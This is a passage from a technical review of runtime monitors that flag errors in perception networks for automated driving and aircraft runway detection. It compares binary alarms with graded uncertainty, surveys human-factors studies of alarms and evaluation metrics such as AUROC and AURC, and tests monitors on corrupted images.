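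A miscalibrated grade can do worse than an alarm. With these losses, the planner should continue when the error probability is below 0.7%, slow between 0.7% and 18%, and stop above that. If the monitor gives the middle frames an error probability of 0.5% instead of 5%, the planner continues through them, and the loss is 3.5 per frame. A developer who set an alarm threshold by counting actual errors would place it below the middle frames' scores, because those are still higher than the best frames' scores. The loss with the alarm would therefore still be 2.775 per frame.

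An alarm thus needs only a well-placed threshold and scores that rank outputs correctly, while a graded uncertainty needs accurate values. Weiss and Tonella's definition of uncertainty quantification requires only correct ranking. Their number must rise with the likelihood of an error, or with its severity when the output is a quantity such as a distance. That is enough for the component they have in mind, which rejects every output whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, but not for a planner that multiplies the number by a penalty.

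### The case for alarms

Requirements are easier to write for an alarm than for a graded uncertainty. A tester can check "miss at most 5% of errors and raise a false alarm on at most 1% of correct outputs" by counting. For a graded uncertainty, the tester needs enough separate data for each level. To be 95% confident that outputs given a 0.1% probability of error are wrong no more often than that, the tester needs about 3,000 independent outputs at that level with no errors.

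An alarm also makes a simple interface between teams or companies, because the software that responds to it has only two cases to handle, and engineers can test both. An alarm can also come with a clear duty to act. After a crash, investigators can check the log to see whether the alarm went off and whether the car responded. If the log shows an uncertainty of 0.3 instead, they first have to decide whether 0.3 should have been enough to brake.

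Zimmermann and colleagues, who built the missed-person monitor KGFP, object that a monitor trained to predict the network's loss learns a proxy instead of the event that matters. With a yes-or-no label for "the detector missed a person", the whole monitor can learn from that event directly. They also expect such a monitor to raise fewer needless alarms, because it can ignore unfamiliar scenes in which the detector still finds everyone.

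This is a good argument for a binary label, but not for a binary output. KGFP already computes a score before applying its threshold, so a developer could calibrate that score and pass it on.

### The case for grades

A graded uncertainty helps most when the system has several ways to respond, as in the example, or when the penalty for a response changes. Suppose the car can only continue or stop, and the penalty for stopping is 60 on a motorway but 20 on an empty street. The planner should stop above an error probability of 6% on the motorway and 2% on the street, so for a frame at 5% it should stop only on the street. If the car spends half its time on each, the average penalty per frame is 2.725 with the grade and 2.95 with the best fixed alarm. A separate alarm threshold for each kind of road would do as well as the grade, but someone would have to list the kinds of road in advance, and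 speed and traffic change continuously.

A calibrated grade can also be combined with other evidence. Suppose the camera network reports an empty road, and its monitor gives a 5% chance that the network missed someone. Lidar then returns a few points that are ten times as likely if a person is there as if the road is empty. If the two sensors err independently, the odds of 1 to 19 become 10 to 19, a probability of 34%, and the car in the example should stop. If the monitor had given 0.1%, the same lidar points would raise the probability to only 1%, and slowing would be enough. An alarm with a threshold at 6% would not go off in either case, so the planner would have to treat them alike.

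Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues prefer to predict the loss partly because an alarm threshold that suits one kind of shift may not suit another. But a graded prediction has the same problem, because the planner still needs values at which to slow or stop, and those values will be wrong in fog if the predicted loss is too low there. The loss also doesn't measure harm, since a poorly placed box around a parked car can raise it as much as one around a child.

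### When people stop responding

If the alarm goes to a person, many false alarms make that person respond later or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry wolf effect. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek studied these responses in four laboratory experiments with 256 participants. In the first, 8% of participants responded to nearly every alarm when half were true, and 90% did so when nine in ten were true. When fewer than about 40% were true, considerably more participants ignored nearly all of them. A perception monitor can easily fall below that level, as in the earlier example where only 15% of alarms were true.

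One proposed remedy is the likelihood alarm, which has two or more levels that indicate how likely the problem is to be real. A collision warning that grows louder as a car gets closer is different because its loudness indicates urgency rather than probability. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms in 1988. Participants performed a tracking task while an automated monitor helped them decide whether a display of four numbers contained a signal. The likelihood alarm could improve how they divided their attention and did not necessarily add to their load. But only four people took part, and the benefit over a binary alarm appeared only when the workload was high.

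The Berlin group ran a larger comparison with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals by doing subtractions under time pressure. Every eight seconds, an automatic check also judged whether a container was faulty, and participants had to decide whether to repair it. They earned points for correct orders and lost points for wrong decisions about containers. Half of the participants had a binary alarm, and the other half had a likelihood alarm that flagged the same containers but split them into red alarms, of which 14 in 16 were true, and less reliable amber warnings. Within each group, half could also open a picture that showed for certain whether the container was faulty.

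| Response | Binary alarm | Red alarm | Amber warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, when checking was impossible | 67% | 99% | 31% |
| Repaired without checking, when checking was possible | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Checked first, when checking was possible | 92% | 37% | 92% |

People with the likelihood alarm trusted it more and completed more orders. They also made fewer wrong decisions about containers when they couldn't check the picture, but both groups did equally well when they could.

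With graded levels, the cry wolf effect moved to the amber warnings. From the alarm's settings, about 29 of its 68 alerts per 100 containers were true. If people who couldn't check responded equally often to true and false alerts of the same colour, both groups repaired about 19 of those 29 faulty containers, but the likelihood alarm cut needless repairs from about 26 to about 13. Saving that effort is useful in a factory, but it doesn't help a driver who ignores an amber warning about a missed pedestrian.

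### More levels or a higher threshold

A later experiment by the Berlin group complicates the case for levels. It compared four alarms on the same kind of task, with no way to check. Participants first learned how often each level was right. The last column shows the average rank for each alarm, with the 59 participants ranked by how many faulty containers they failed to repair. A lower rank means fewer missed repairs.

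| Alarm | Share of alerts that were true | Average rank for missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, low threshold | 43% | 34.7 |
| Binary, higher threshold | 69% | 14.0 |
| Three levels | 88% red, 29% yellow | 39.9 |
| Four levels | 88% red, 50% amber, 18% yellow | 31.6 |

The binary alarm with the higher threshold did best. It was set to a level at which it would fail to flag about 8 of every 30 faulty containers, compared with about one for the low-threshold alarm. People using the high-threshold alarm still missed fewer faults overall, because they responded to every alarm. The three-level alarm was not significantly better than the low-threshold binary one on any measure. The four-level alarm helped people tell faulty containers from intact ones, but many used it as if it had fewer levels. Ten of 14 ignored nearly all yellow warnings, and half responded to amber as they did to red. This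 time, the type of alarm made no difference to the number of orders completed.

A developer who wants people to take a perception monitor's alarms seriously needs a better signal, and raising the threshold is no substitute. Nearly a third of the containers in the experiment were faulty, but perception errors are much rarer. Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong, and the monitor separates errors from correct outputs as well as the experiment's alarms did. If its scores follow the bell curves that the experiment assumed, a threshold high enough to make 69% of alarms true would catch only about 2% of errors.

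Other results on alarm levels are also mixed. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey found that a likelihood alarm had no benefit over a binary one when checking was possible but took more effort. Colcombe tested alerts about nearby air traffic in four experiments on a cockpit display. More false alarms made people worse at tracking and at a memory task, and replacing two-stage alerts with three-stage ones did not offset this. Extra levels seem to help most when people are busy and can't easily check the alarms, but the three-level alarm in the second Berlin experiment showed no clear gain under those conditions.

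### Uncertainty displays in cars

Graded uncertainty has done better in driving-simulator experiments, although most of them tested it together with an alarm. In *Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019), 36 drivers used automated steering and cruise control while doing a task on a tablet. Six seconds before the automation failed, 19 of them heard a beep and saw a picture of hands on a steering wheel, which was a request to take over. The other 17 had a permanent display of seven bars that showed how reliable the automation was. When the bars fell below a marked threshold, also six seconds before the failure, the display turned orange and gave the same beep.

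| Drivers who acted before the failure | Takeover request | Reliability display |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel, no visible cue to the failure | 100% | 94% |
| Took over, no visible cue | 41% | 82% |
| Took over, visible cue | 37% | 94% |

Nearly all drivers put their hands on the wheel in time, but many of those with only the takeover request then waited for the failure to happen. When there was no cue from the road, drivers with only the request took over an average of 0.6 seconds before the failure, compared with 2.7 seconds for drivers with the bars. Nobody without either display took over before a failure that had no such cue.

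The bars had begun to fall before the beep, so these drivers had more notice, and Hopkins suggests this as a reason they took over sooner. An earlier alarm might have had the same effect. Both displays also warned of every failure that drivers couldn't foresee, so the experiment shows how drivers use a good warning but not what happens when the monitor misses an error.

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, in *Automation Transparency*, tested what a graded display of uncertainty adds to an alarm. For 20 minutes, 34 participants searched for shapes on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself along a motorway. One group also had a display of a beating heart, whose rate rose from 50 to 140 beats a minute as fog thickened. At the end, the car approached a stopped vehicle in thick fog, and everyone received a takeover request seven seconds before the collision point.

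At the closest point, drivers with the heartbeat display were 2.77 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.64 seconds for drivers without it. They did not react significantly faster (2.09 against 2.36 seconds), so their larger margin probably came from knowing more about the traffic around them when the request arrived. Their trust also fell as the fog thickened, while the other group's did not change.

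Drivers with the display reported more effort and solved fewer search tasks than drivers without it, even when it showed the lowest uncertainty. Before the takeover request, they spent about 12% of their time looking at the display rather than the road. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep checking it this often over months of uneventful driving. Fog is also an easy cause of uncertainty to convey, because drivers can see it themselves.

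Earlier displays gave somewhat different results. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, a schematic face looked uncertain whenever the situation was unclear, and this too left drivers further from a collision. Helldin and colleagues tested seven bars like those Hopkins later used. According to Kunze and colleagues, drivers who had the bars looked away from the road for longer than the control group but took over faster. Both findings conflict with the heartbeat experiment, in which the display took time away from the other task and did not make reactions significantly faster. The experiments differed in their displays, tasks and number of failures, and it isn't clear which of these differences explains the conflict.

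### Uncertain about different things

A driver might find a grade easier to use if it showed high uncertainty about the same things the driver was unsure of. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, tested whether human and network uncertainty match, using three sets of everyday images that several people had labelled. They treated disagreement between the labels as human uncertainty and compared it with the uncertainty of image classifiers, which they estimated with six methods.

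| Images | Best correlation, ordinary training | Correlation after training on human disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-N | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet-16H | 0.35 | 0.47 |

A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Even the correlation of 0.35 means that one kind of uncertainty accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. The correlations may be low partly because two of the sets had only about four to six human judgements per image, too few to measure disagreement precisely. However, the correlation was only 0.24 for the set with fifty judgements per image.

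Mendes and colleagues see this as a problem for systems that pass doubtful cases to people, and suggest that closer agreement between the network's uncertainty and people's could make alarms less of a burden. But a monitor is meant to predict the network's errors, and a person may have no trouble with an image that the network gets wrong. Those are the cases where a handover is most useful. If the two kinds of uncertainty agreed perfectly, the network would hand over only images that people also found hard.

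The mismatch creates a problem for displays. A driver who sees a clear road and a high uncertainty value may take the value for a false alarm, even when the network is about to fail. And a driver who sees an ambiguous shape in the dusk shouldn't assume that the network's uncertainty will also be high. Showing the reason for the uncertainty, such as a dirty lens or a disagreement with lidar, might help with the first problem, but the display can't do this if the monitor outputs only a number.

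### Designs in between

A monitor with a few levels can keep most of the benefits of both an alarm and a graded uncertainty. In the example of the car that can continue, slow or stop, a monitor with three levels, separated at 0.7% and 18%, has a loss of 2.15 per frame, the same as the full grade. When the losses are fixed, a system never needs more levels than it has responses. Each level can also have its own testable requirement, such as an error rate below 0.7% for outputs at the lowest level. But the developer has to set two thresholds instead of one, and needs enough errors near each threshold to set it well.

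It also makes sense to give people no more alarm levels than they have responses. The participants who merged levels of the four-level alarm could only repair or not repair. A middle level is more useful if it calls for a different response from the top one. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried this with drivers in *Beyond mere takeover requests*. Twelve seconds before a zebra crossing, the car prompted the driver to watch the road, and seven seconds later it requested a takeover if it had detected pedestrians crossing. Drivers responded to the takeover request sooner and kept a longer minimum time to collision than with a takeover request alone, which also came five seconds before the collision. They also reported a lower workload and more trust.

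The first request depended on the location, not on any error score, so it worked even though the car had not yet detected anyone. A developer can use this approach wherever errors are known to be likely, such as at crossings or roadworks, but it does not help at places nobody thought to mark.

Another option is to attach a grade to an alarm. Hopkins's bars do this for drivers, and a planner can do the same with one extra rule, that the grade may make the car more cautious than the alarm requires but never less. Suppose the alarm's threshold is based on counted errors, the alarm always slows the car, and a high enough grade stops it. If the monitor then gives the middle frames 0.005 instead of 0.05, the alarm still slows the car, and the cost stays at 2.15 instead of rising to 3.5. If it gives them 0.6, the car stops needlessly and the cost rises to 3.95. Miscalibration can therefore make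 the trip slower and less comfortable, but it can't remove the alarm's protection. The rule doesn't help with an error whose score is too low to trigger the alarm.

The table sets out which form suits which situation.

| Situation | Form to prefer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses with fixed costs | Alarm | A grade would lead to the same actions |
| Several responses with fixed costs | One level per response | As good as a full grade and easier to test |
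| Costs that change with speed or place | Calibrated grade | The right threshold moves with the situation |
| Combination with another sensor | Calibrated grade | An alarm hides how strong the evidence is |
| Enough past errors to place a threshold, too few to calibrate | Alarm | It needs only the right order of scores |
| A required limit on missed errors | Alarm, with a grade that can only add caution | The limit holds even if the grade is miscalibrated, as long as new errors resemble the old ones |
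| A driver busy with another task | Early request to watch the road, then an alarm | Each level asks for a different action |
| A person who can check the evidence quickly | Alarm or a few levels | Checking corrects most wrong decisions with either |
| Errors that receive normal scores | Neither | Only a different source of evidence can reveal them |

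## Measuring how good a monitor is

Alarms and graded uncertainties both start from an error score, so most tests of monitors measure how well that score separates errors from correct outputs. Researchers use several measures, and each leaves out something that matters in operation. The same monitor, with the same scores, can therefore rank first by one measure and lower by another.

### Ranking measures

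AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct output. It is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but a deployed alarm needs one. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* points out that a high AUROC suggests a good threshold exists, but the developer may still have difficulty finding it.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how common errors are, so a monitor can have a high AUROC even if nearly all its alarms are false. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the measure for this reason.

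The false alarm rate at 95% detection is measured at a single threshold, the one at which the monitor catches 95% of errors. This may be far from any threshold the system could use. Suppose one monitor catches 60% of errors at a false alarm rate of 1%, but has to flag 70% of correct outputs to catch 95% of errors. Another catches only 20% of errors at the 1% rate, but has to flag only 40% of correct outputs to catch 95%. The second monitor scores better on this measure, although the first would catch three times as many errors in a car that can tolerate only 1% false alarms.

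The name of this measure is also ambiguous. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) treats familiar inputs as the positive class, so its "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" is the share of unfamiliar inputs the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. This is the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate, the reverse of the measure above.

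Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of errors that raise an alarm. Together they describe a monitor's performance at one threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) averages precision over all levels of recall, but its value depends on the error rate. A random score gets an AUPR equal to the share of outputs that are wrong, so an AUPR of 40% is excellent if 1% of outputs are wrong and worse than random if half are. If a study treats correct outputs as the positive class and 99% of outputs are correct, a random score gets an AUPR of 99%.

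### Mixed conditions

AUROC compares every error with every correct output, including outputs from different conditions. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) proves that one score can therefore have a higher AUROC than another in every condition but a lower one when the conditions are mixed.

Suppose monitor A gives every foggy image a higher score than every clear one, but ranks errors perfectly within each group. Its AUROC is 100% in fog and 100% in clear weather. On an equal mix with the same error rate in both, a quarter of the comparisons are between an error in clear weather and a correct output in fog. Monitor A ranks all of these pairs incorrectly, so its AUROC drops to 75%. Monitor B, which ranks 80% of pairs of every kind correctly, has a lower AUROC than A in each condition but a higher one on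 the mix.

The lower figure reflects a real weakness if the alarm has only one threshold, because any threshold low enough to catch errors in clear weather would reject every foggy image. Monitor A would be perfect with a separate threshold for fog.

Such reversals seem uncommon for simple confidence scores. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared four such scores on one image classifier, using photographs with artificial corruptions. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the same score performed best in all four families of corruption, and on held-out images it also did so for every possible mix of the families. When they separated the images into 15 individual types of corruption, the same score performed best across all types in 14 comparisons. Ten of these results held for every mix, three were undecided, and one reversed by at least five percentage points. Developers should therefore report AUROC for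 each condition as well as for the whole test set.

### Risk and coverage

Another group of measures tracks how the error rate among accepted outputs changes as the system rejects more outputs. Coverage is the share of outputs that the system accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines selective risk more generally, as the average of any loss over the accepted outputs. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, and the area under it (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower AURC is better.

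This average depends heavily on errors with very low error scores. Suppose a network produces ten outputs, two of them wrong, and two monitors sort them from least to most suspect. Monitor C puts the errors first and last, while monitor D puts them fifth and sixth. Both have an AUROC of 50%. With C, the selective risk is 100% when the system accepts one output, 50% when it accepts two, and so on, for an AURC of 30%. With D, the AURC is 15%. Yet if the system accepts nine outputs, it accepts one error with C and two with D. C's AURC is twice as bad because of its high selective risk when the system rejects nearly everything.

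Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found the same problem when comparing two classifiers on CIFAR-10. One was more accurate and its confidence score ranked errors better, but the other had the better AURC. The cause was a handful of the more accurate classifier's 446 errors, which it had made with high confidence. The images in that handful were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC had partly measured annotation mistakes.

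Traub and colleagues propose to count accepted errors as a share of all outputs, not only of accepted ones. Averaging this share over all levels of coverage gives the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). If a is the network's accuracy,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

A perfect monitor's AUGRC is the last term alone, and a random monitor's is half the network's error rate. Monitors C and D have the same AUGRC. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores by AUGRC instead of AURC, the top three changed on five of six datasets.

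If two scores monitor the same network, a is the same for both. By the formula, AUGRC and AUROC must then rank them identically, so AUGRC is unnecessary for ranking them. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) makes this point and confirms the formula on its own results.

Many researchers still use excess AURC, which subtracts the AURC of a perfect monitor and is meant to isolate the quality of the ranking. Excess AURC still weights confident errors the same way AURC does. Shin and Kim report three measures side by side, and their results show the effect. On one network, a score called TrustScore was marginally better by excess AURC than softmax confidence combined with the size of the feature vector, but its AUROC was two percentage points lower.

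### Networks with different accuracy

Comparing monitors by AUROC can be misleading when they belong to different networks. In the table, the less accurate network has the monitor with the better AUROC. The last row assumes that the error scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| | Less accurate network | More accurate network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| AUROC of its monitor | 90% | 85% |
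| AUGRC | 1.40% | 0.84% |
| Errors accepted per 1,000 images if the system rejects 100 | 44 | 24 |

The more accurate network has the weaker monitor but lets through far fewer errors, because it makes only half as many to begin with.

Such comparisons are common, because some methods for estimating uncertainty also change the network. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared the error predictor ConfidNet with the softmax confidence of a network with Monte Carlo dropout. ConfidNet had the better AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but dropout made the classifier more accurate. The dropout system had the better AURC, which takes accuracy into account, with 0.52% against 0.53% on CIFAR-10 and 6.7% against 7.3% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 difference is too small to mean much, especially since a few confident errors can shift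 AURC.

### The softmax baseline

This comparison was part of FD-Shifts, a benchmark in which Jaeger and colleagues tested methods from four research fields on the same task of catching a classifier's errors. They used six image datasets and several kinds of change in the data, including corrupted images, unseen varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. None of the methods from the literature beat softmax confidence, with or without dropout, across the full range of datasets and changes.

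Methods designed for novelty detection did best only on new classes, mainly those very different from the training data. The table shows AURC for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
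| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

For the tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues removed the familiar images that the network had misclassified. The last three rows therefore show how well each score separates new classes from correct outputs, but not how well it detects errors on familiar images.

They also found that rounding errors can make the softmax baseline look worse than it is. Softmax values close to 1 can round to exactly 1, and the monitor then can't rank them. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, calculating softmax with 64-bit instead of the usual 32-bit numbers raised AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9%. When a new method beats softmax by a few points, this rounding error may be the reason.

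Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure, but Traub and colleagues, including Jaeger, later replaced it with AUGRC. Closely matched methods in FD-Shifts may therefore change order, but the main finding has held up in newer tests. Shin and Kim report detailed results for three networks, averaged over 77 kinds of altered images. No other score used alone beat softmax on excess AURC, AUGRC or AUROC. The improvements came from combining softmax with a feature distance.

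Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, instead changed each image slightly and checked whether the network's answer stayed the same. They used six mild changes, such as a small rotation or a slight blur. On unaltered test images, the resulting score was worse than softmax in every family of networks. For convolutional networks that were not retrained, its AUROC was 5.7 points lower, and it needed 8 to 15 times the computation. This is because a small change can reverse the answer only if the top two raw scores were already close, which the original output already shows.

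The finding has two exceptions. Under noise, the consistency check added information about errors, but this did not hold for kinds of change that were absent when Kalita and Singh fitted the combination. Under deliberate attacks, the check distinguished attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 83%, compared with 37% for softmax. An attack can raise the network's confidence, so softmax tended to rank attacked images as more trustworthy than clean ones. Softmax is therefore the baseline for judging other monitors, except where something has corrupted the network's confidence.

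### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that show how a monitor affects the system around it, which ranking measures do not show.

- **Safety gain** is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it.
- **Residual hazard** is how much less safe the monitored system is than one with a perfect network.
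- **Availability cost** is how much of its mission the system fails to accomplish because of the monitor.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the network without a monitor. Safety gain can be negative, for example if false alarms make a car brake hard on a motorway. Selective risk cannot reflect this harm, because it is calculated only from the accepted outputs.

In this general form, the measures depend on everything that happens after an output, so they usually require a simulator. Ferreira and colleagues describe tests that replay the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the dangerous situations it prevented and the interventions that were unnecessary. With only a set of labelled images, a developer can make two simplifying assumptions, that every accepted error is equally dangerous and that every rejection is safe. The measures then become shares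 of all n images:

safety gain = errors rejected / n

residual hazard = errors accepted / n

availability cost = correct outputs rejected / n

AUGRC averages this form of residual hazard over all levels of coverage. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same three measures for a monitor in a driving system, and Dario and colleagues use them for their runway detector.

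### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues trained YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. At their strict IoU threshold of 0.7, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of images.

Three monitors checked each image in series, and the system accepted an output only if all three accepted it. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, and the OOD monitor looked for extreme values of brightness and three other image properties. The feature-based monitor, which Dario and colleagues call an OMS monitor, applied box abstraction to the detector's internal features.

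The first three columns of figures are from the study, and the other three follow from them.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Rejections justified | Accepted images that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 22% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 21% | 19.9% |
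| Feature-based | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 38% | 18.1% |
| ODD and feature-based | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 27% | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 24% | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, the system catches 0.097 / 0.202, or 48%, of the errors. It rejects 0.097 + 0.311, or 40.8%, of all images, and only 24% of these rejections are justified. Among the 59.2% of images that it accepts, the error rate is 0.105 / 0.592, or 17.7%, only slightly below the 20.2% of the unmonitored detector. The monitors almost halve the residual hazard, but mostly because the system uses the detector less often.

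A monitor that rejected images at random would be right in 20.2% of its rejections, because 20.2% of the images have errors. The ODD monitor is right in 22% of about 450 rejections and the OOD monitor in 21% of about 420, so chance could explain both differences from random rejection. The feature-based monitor is clearly better, at 38%.

The two weaker monitors add little skill to the feature-based one. Together they reject another 30.2% of all images, and 19% of those rejections are justified. Random rejections among the images that the feature-based monitor accepted would be justified 18% of the time.

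The safety gains of the individual monitors nearly add up when the monitors work together, which shows only that the monitors don't mostly reject the same images. Dario and colleagues, who point out this pattern, take it as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but random rejections would add up in the same way. If the three monitors caught errors independently, each at its actual rate, together they would catch 51% of errors, slightly more than the actual 48%.

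The extra monitors might still be worthwhile if missed errors are very costly. Suppose a missed error is c times as bad as rejecting a correct output. The cost per image is then

c × residual hazard + availability cost

| Monitors | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 4.5 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **0.20** | 0.61 | 0.91 | 2.02 |
| Feature-based | 0.23 | **0.55** | 0.80 | 1.69 |
| ODD and feature-based | 0.33 | 0.58 | **0.77** | 1.47 |
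| All three | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.36 |
| Reject every image | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.80** |

The feature-based monitor alone is the best choice when c is between about 1.7 and 4. Above about 4.7, rejecting every image is better, which means not using the detector at all. The combination of all three monitors has no clear advantage at any value of c. A missed error during landing could easily be more than ten times as bad as a lost output, so on these assumptions neither the detector nor its monitors are good enough.

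The assumptions are strict, however, because they treat even a slightly misplaced box as a full hazard, and an aircraft may need only some of the many images it processes on each approach. The test also undervalues two of the monitors. The ODD monitor is meant to enforce the operating conditions, not to find errors, and the OOD monitor was much more active on the deliberately corrupted images in a second experiment. Dario and colleagues did not try to optimise availability, and they conclude that it is still too low for safety-critical systems.

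### Comparing an alarm with a graded uncertainty

AUROC is an unfair way to compare an alarm with a graded uncertainty. The feature-based runway monitor has only one setting, at which it catches 19.8% of errors with a false alarm rate of 8.3%. Standard software joins this point to the ends of the curve with straight lines, which gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.198 − 0.083) / 2, or 56%. Any alarm made from a graded score loses area in this way, even though the alarm and the score reject the same inputs at the chosen threshold.

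A fair comparison tests both monitors on the same network and images, with the same definition of an error, so that both have the same errors to detect. Movahhedrad and colleagues exclude comparisons between monitors of different networks because each network makes its own errors. If the graded uncertainty requires a retrained network, the developer should compare the two complete systems by residual hazard and availability cost. The test images also need to come from enough separate scenes. In the runway study, the 2,212 images show only 79 runways.

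The alarm and the graded uncertainty should also reject the same share of outputs when they are compared. The feature-based runway monitor rejects 10.6% of images and leaves a residual hazard of 0.162, while random rejection of the same share would leave 0.181. A developer can set the graded score's threshold to reject 10.6% as well, then check whether the residual hazard is below 0.162. If it is, the availability cost must also be lower, because the number of rejections is the same. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compares graded scores in this way. In one of its tests, one score caught 49% of failures when it flagged a tenth of the images, and ordinary confidence caught 41%.

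This comparison still leaves out the main advantage of graded uncertainty, which appears when the planner can respond in more than two ways. To measure that advantage, the developer has to test the alarm and the graded uncertainty in the same situations, with the same possible responses and the same penalty for each outcome. If the alarm always stopped the car while the graded uncertainty could slow it, the test would mostly compare stopping with slowing.

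AURC cannot replace this test. *UtilityBench* (2026), a study of language models, proves that two systems can have the same AURC although one makes much more serious errors, and that the system with the lower utility can have the better AURC. The developer should also set the alarm's threshold and the planner's rules on separate data before the test. Otherwise the graded uncertainty has an unfair advantage, because it has more settings that can be adjusted after seeing the results.

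## Testing against errors that are hard to predict

Every miss rate is measured on a particular collection of errors. The developer can collect only errors that have already occurred or that somebody has thought of, so the collection leaves out unforeseen kinds. The developer can still test how well a monitor detects kinds of error that were not used to build it.

### What makes an error hard to predict

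Some errors are hard to predict because the network is confident when it makes them, as when the digit classifier was over 95% confident about thousands of pictures of clothing. Softmax confidence and entropy cannot detect such errors. An ensemble can detect them if its networks disagree, and a feature distance can if the clothing lies far from the digits in feature space.

An input can also look familiar and still lead to an error, like the ordinary photo of a frog that a CIFAR-10 classifier got wrong. Checks on the image and distances in feature space give normal scores in such cases. Low confidence can reveal the error, and a trained error predictor can detect it if its training data included similar errors. If the network was confident, only evidence from outside the network can help, such as lidar or the known dimensions of a runway.

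Some errors have causes that never occurred in the data used to build the monitor, choose its threshold or calibrate it. An error predictor has no relevant examples of these errors to learn from. Confidence, feature distances and image checks don't need such examples, but they respond only if the new cause affects them. Rules about the physical world are more dependable for these errors, because a five-metre-tall pedestrian is implausible whatever caused the detection.

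A single cause can make both the network and the monitor miss an object. If glare hides a pedestrian from the camera, the image, the features and the output contain no trace of that person. A monitor that relies on this camera might detect the glare, but it cannot detect the pedestrian. Another kind of sensor can, unless the same cause affects it too, as heavy fog affects both cameras and lidar.

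Unlike other sources of error, an attacker can search for inputs that the monitor accepts. Ferreira and colleagues expect such inputs to fool general-purpose monitors and recommend monitors designed specifically for attacks. Schotschneider and colleagues describe one such monitor, by Liu and colleagues, which measures how much an image can change before the network's answer changes. On two sets of small images, this margin was much smaller for attacked images than for correctly classified ones. A second sensor can also help if the attacker cannot manipulate it. Researchers have often overestimated detectors that they tested only against attackers who did not know about them.

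### Corrupted runway images

Dario and colleagues took two of their runway monitors, both trained only on clean images, and tested them on corrupted ones. They applied five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity to their 2,212 test images. The input monitor checks for extreme values of brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and the feature monitor applies box abstraction to the detector's last layer.

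The table shows results for five of the fifteen conditions and for clean images. "False alarms" is the share of correct outputs that the monitor rejected.

| Images | Detector wrong | Input monitor: errors caught | Input monitor: false alarms | Feature monitor: errors caught | Feature monitor: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Mild Gaussian noise | 32% | 100% | 99.7% | 12% | 17% |
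| Heavy Gaussian noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Heavy brightness | 61% | 100% | 100% | 34% | 25% |

Mild Gaussian noise adds a small random change to every pixel. Under this noise, the input monitor caught every error the detector made, for a safety gain of 0.319. But it rejected 99.8% of all images, including nearly all of those the detector had processed correctly, for an availability cost of 0.679. The noise makes neighbouring pixels differ, which probably pushed the entropy and the amount of edges outside the training range in almost every image. The monitor detected the noise, but it gave no information about which noisy images the detector got wrong. Switching the detector off whenever there was noise would have kept the aircraft just as safe and no less able to land by camera.

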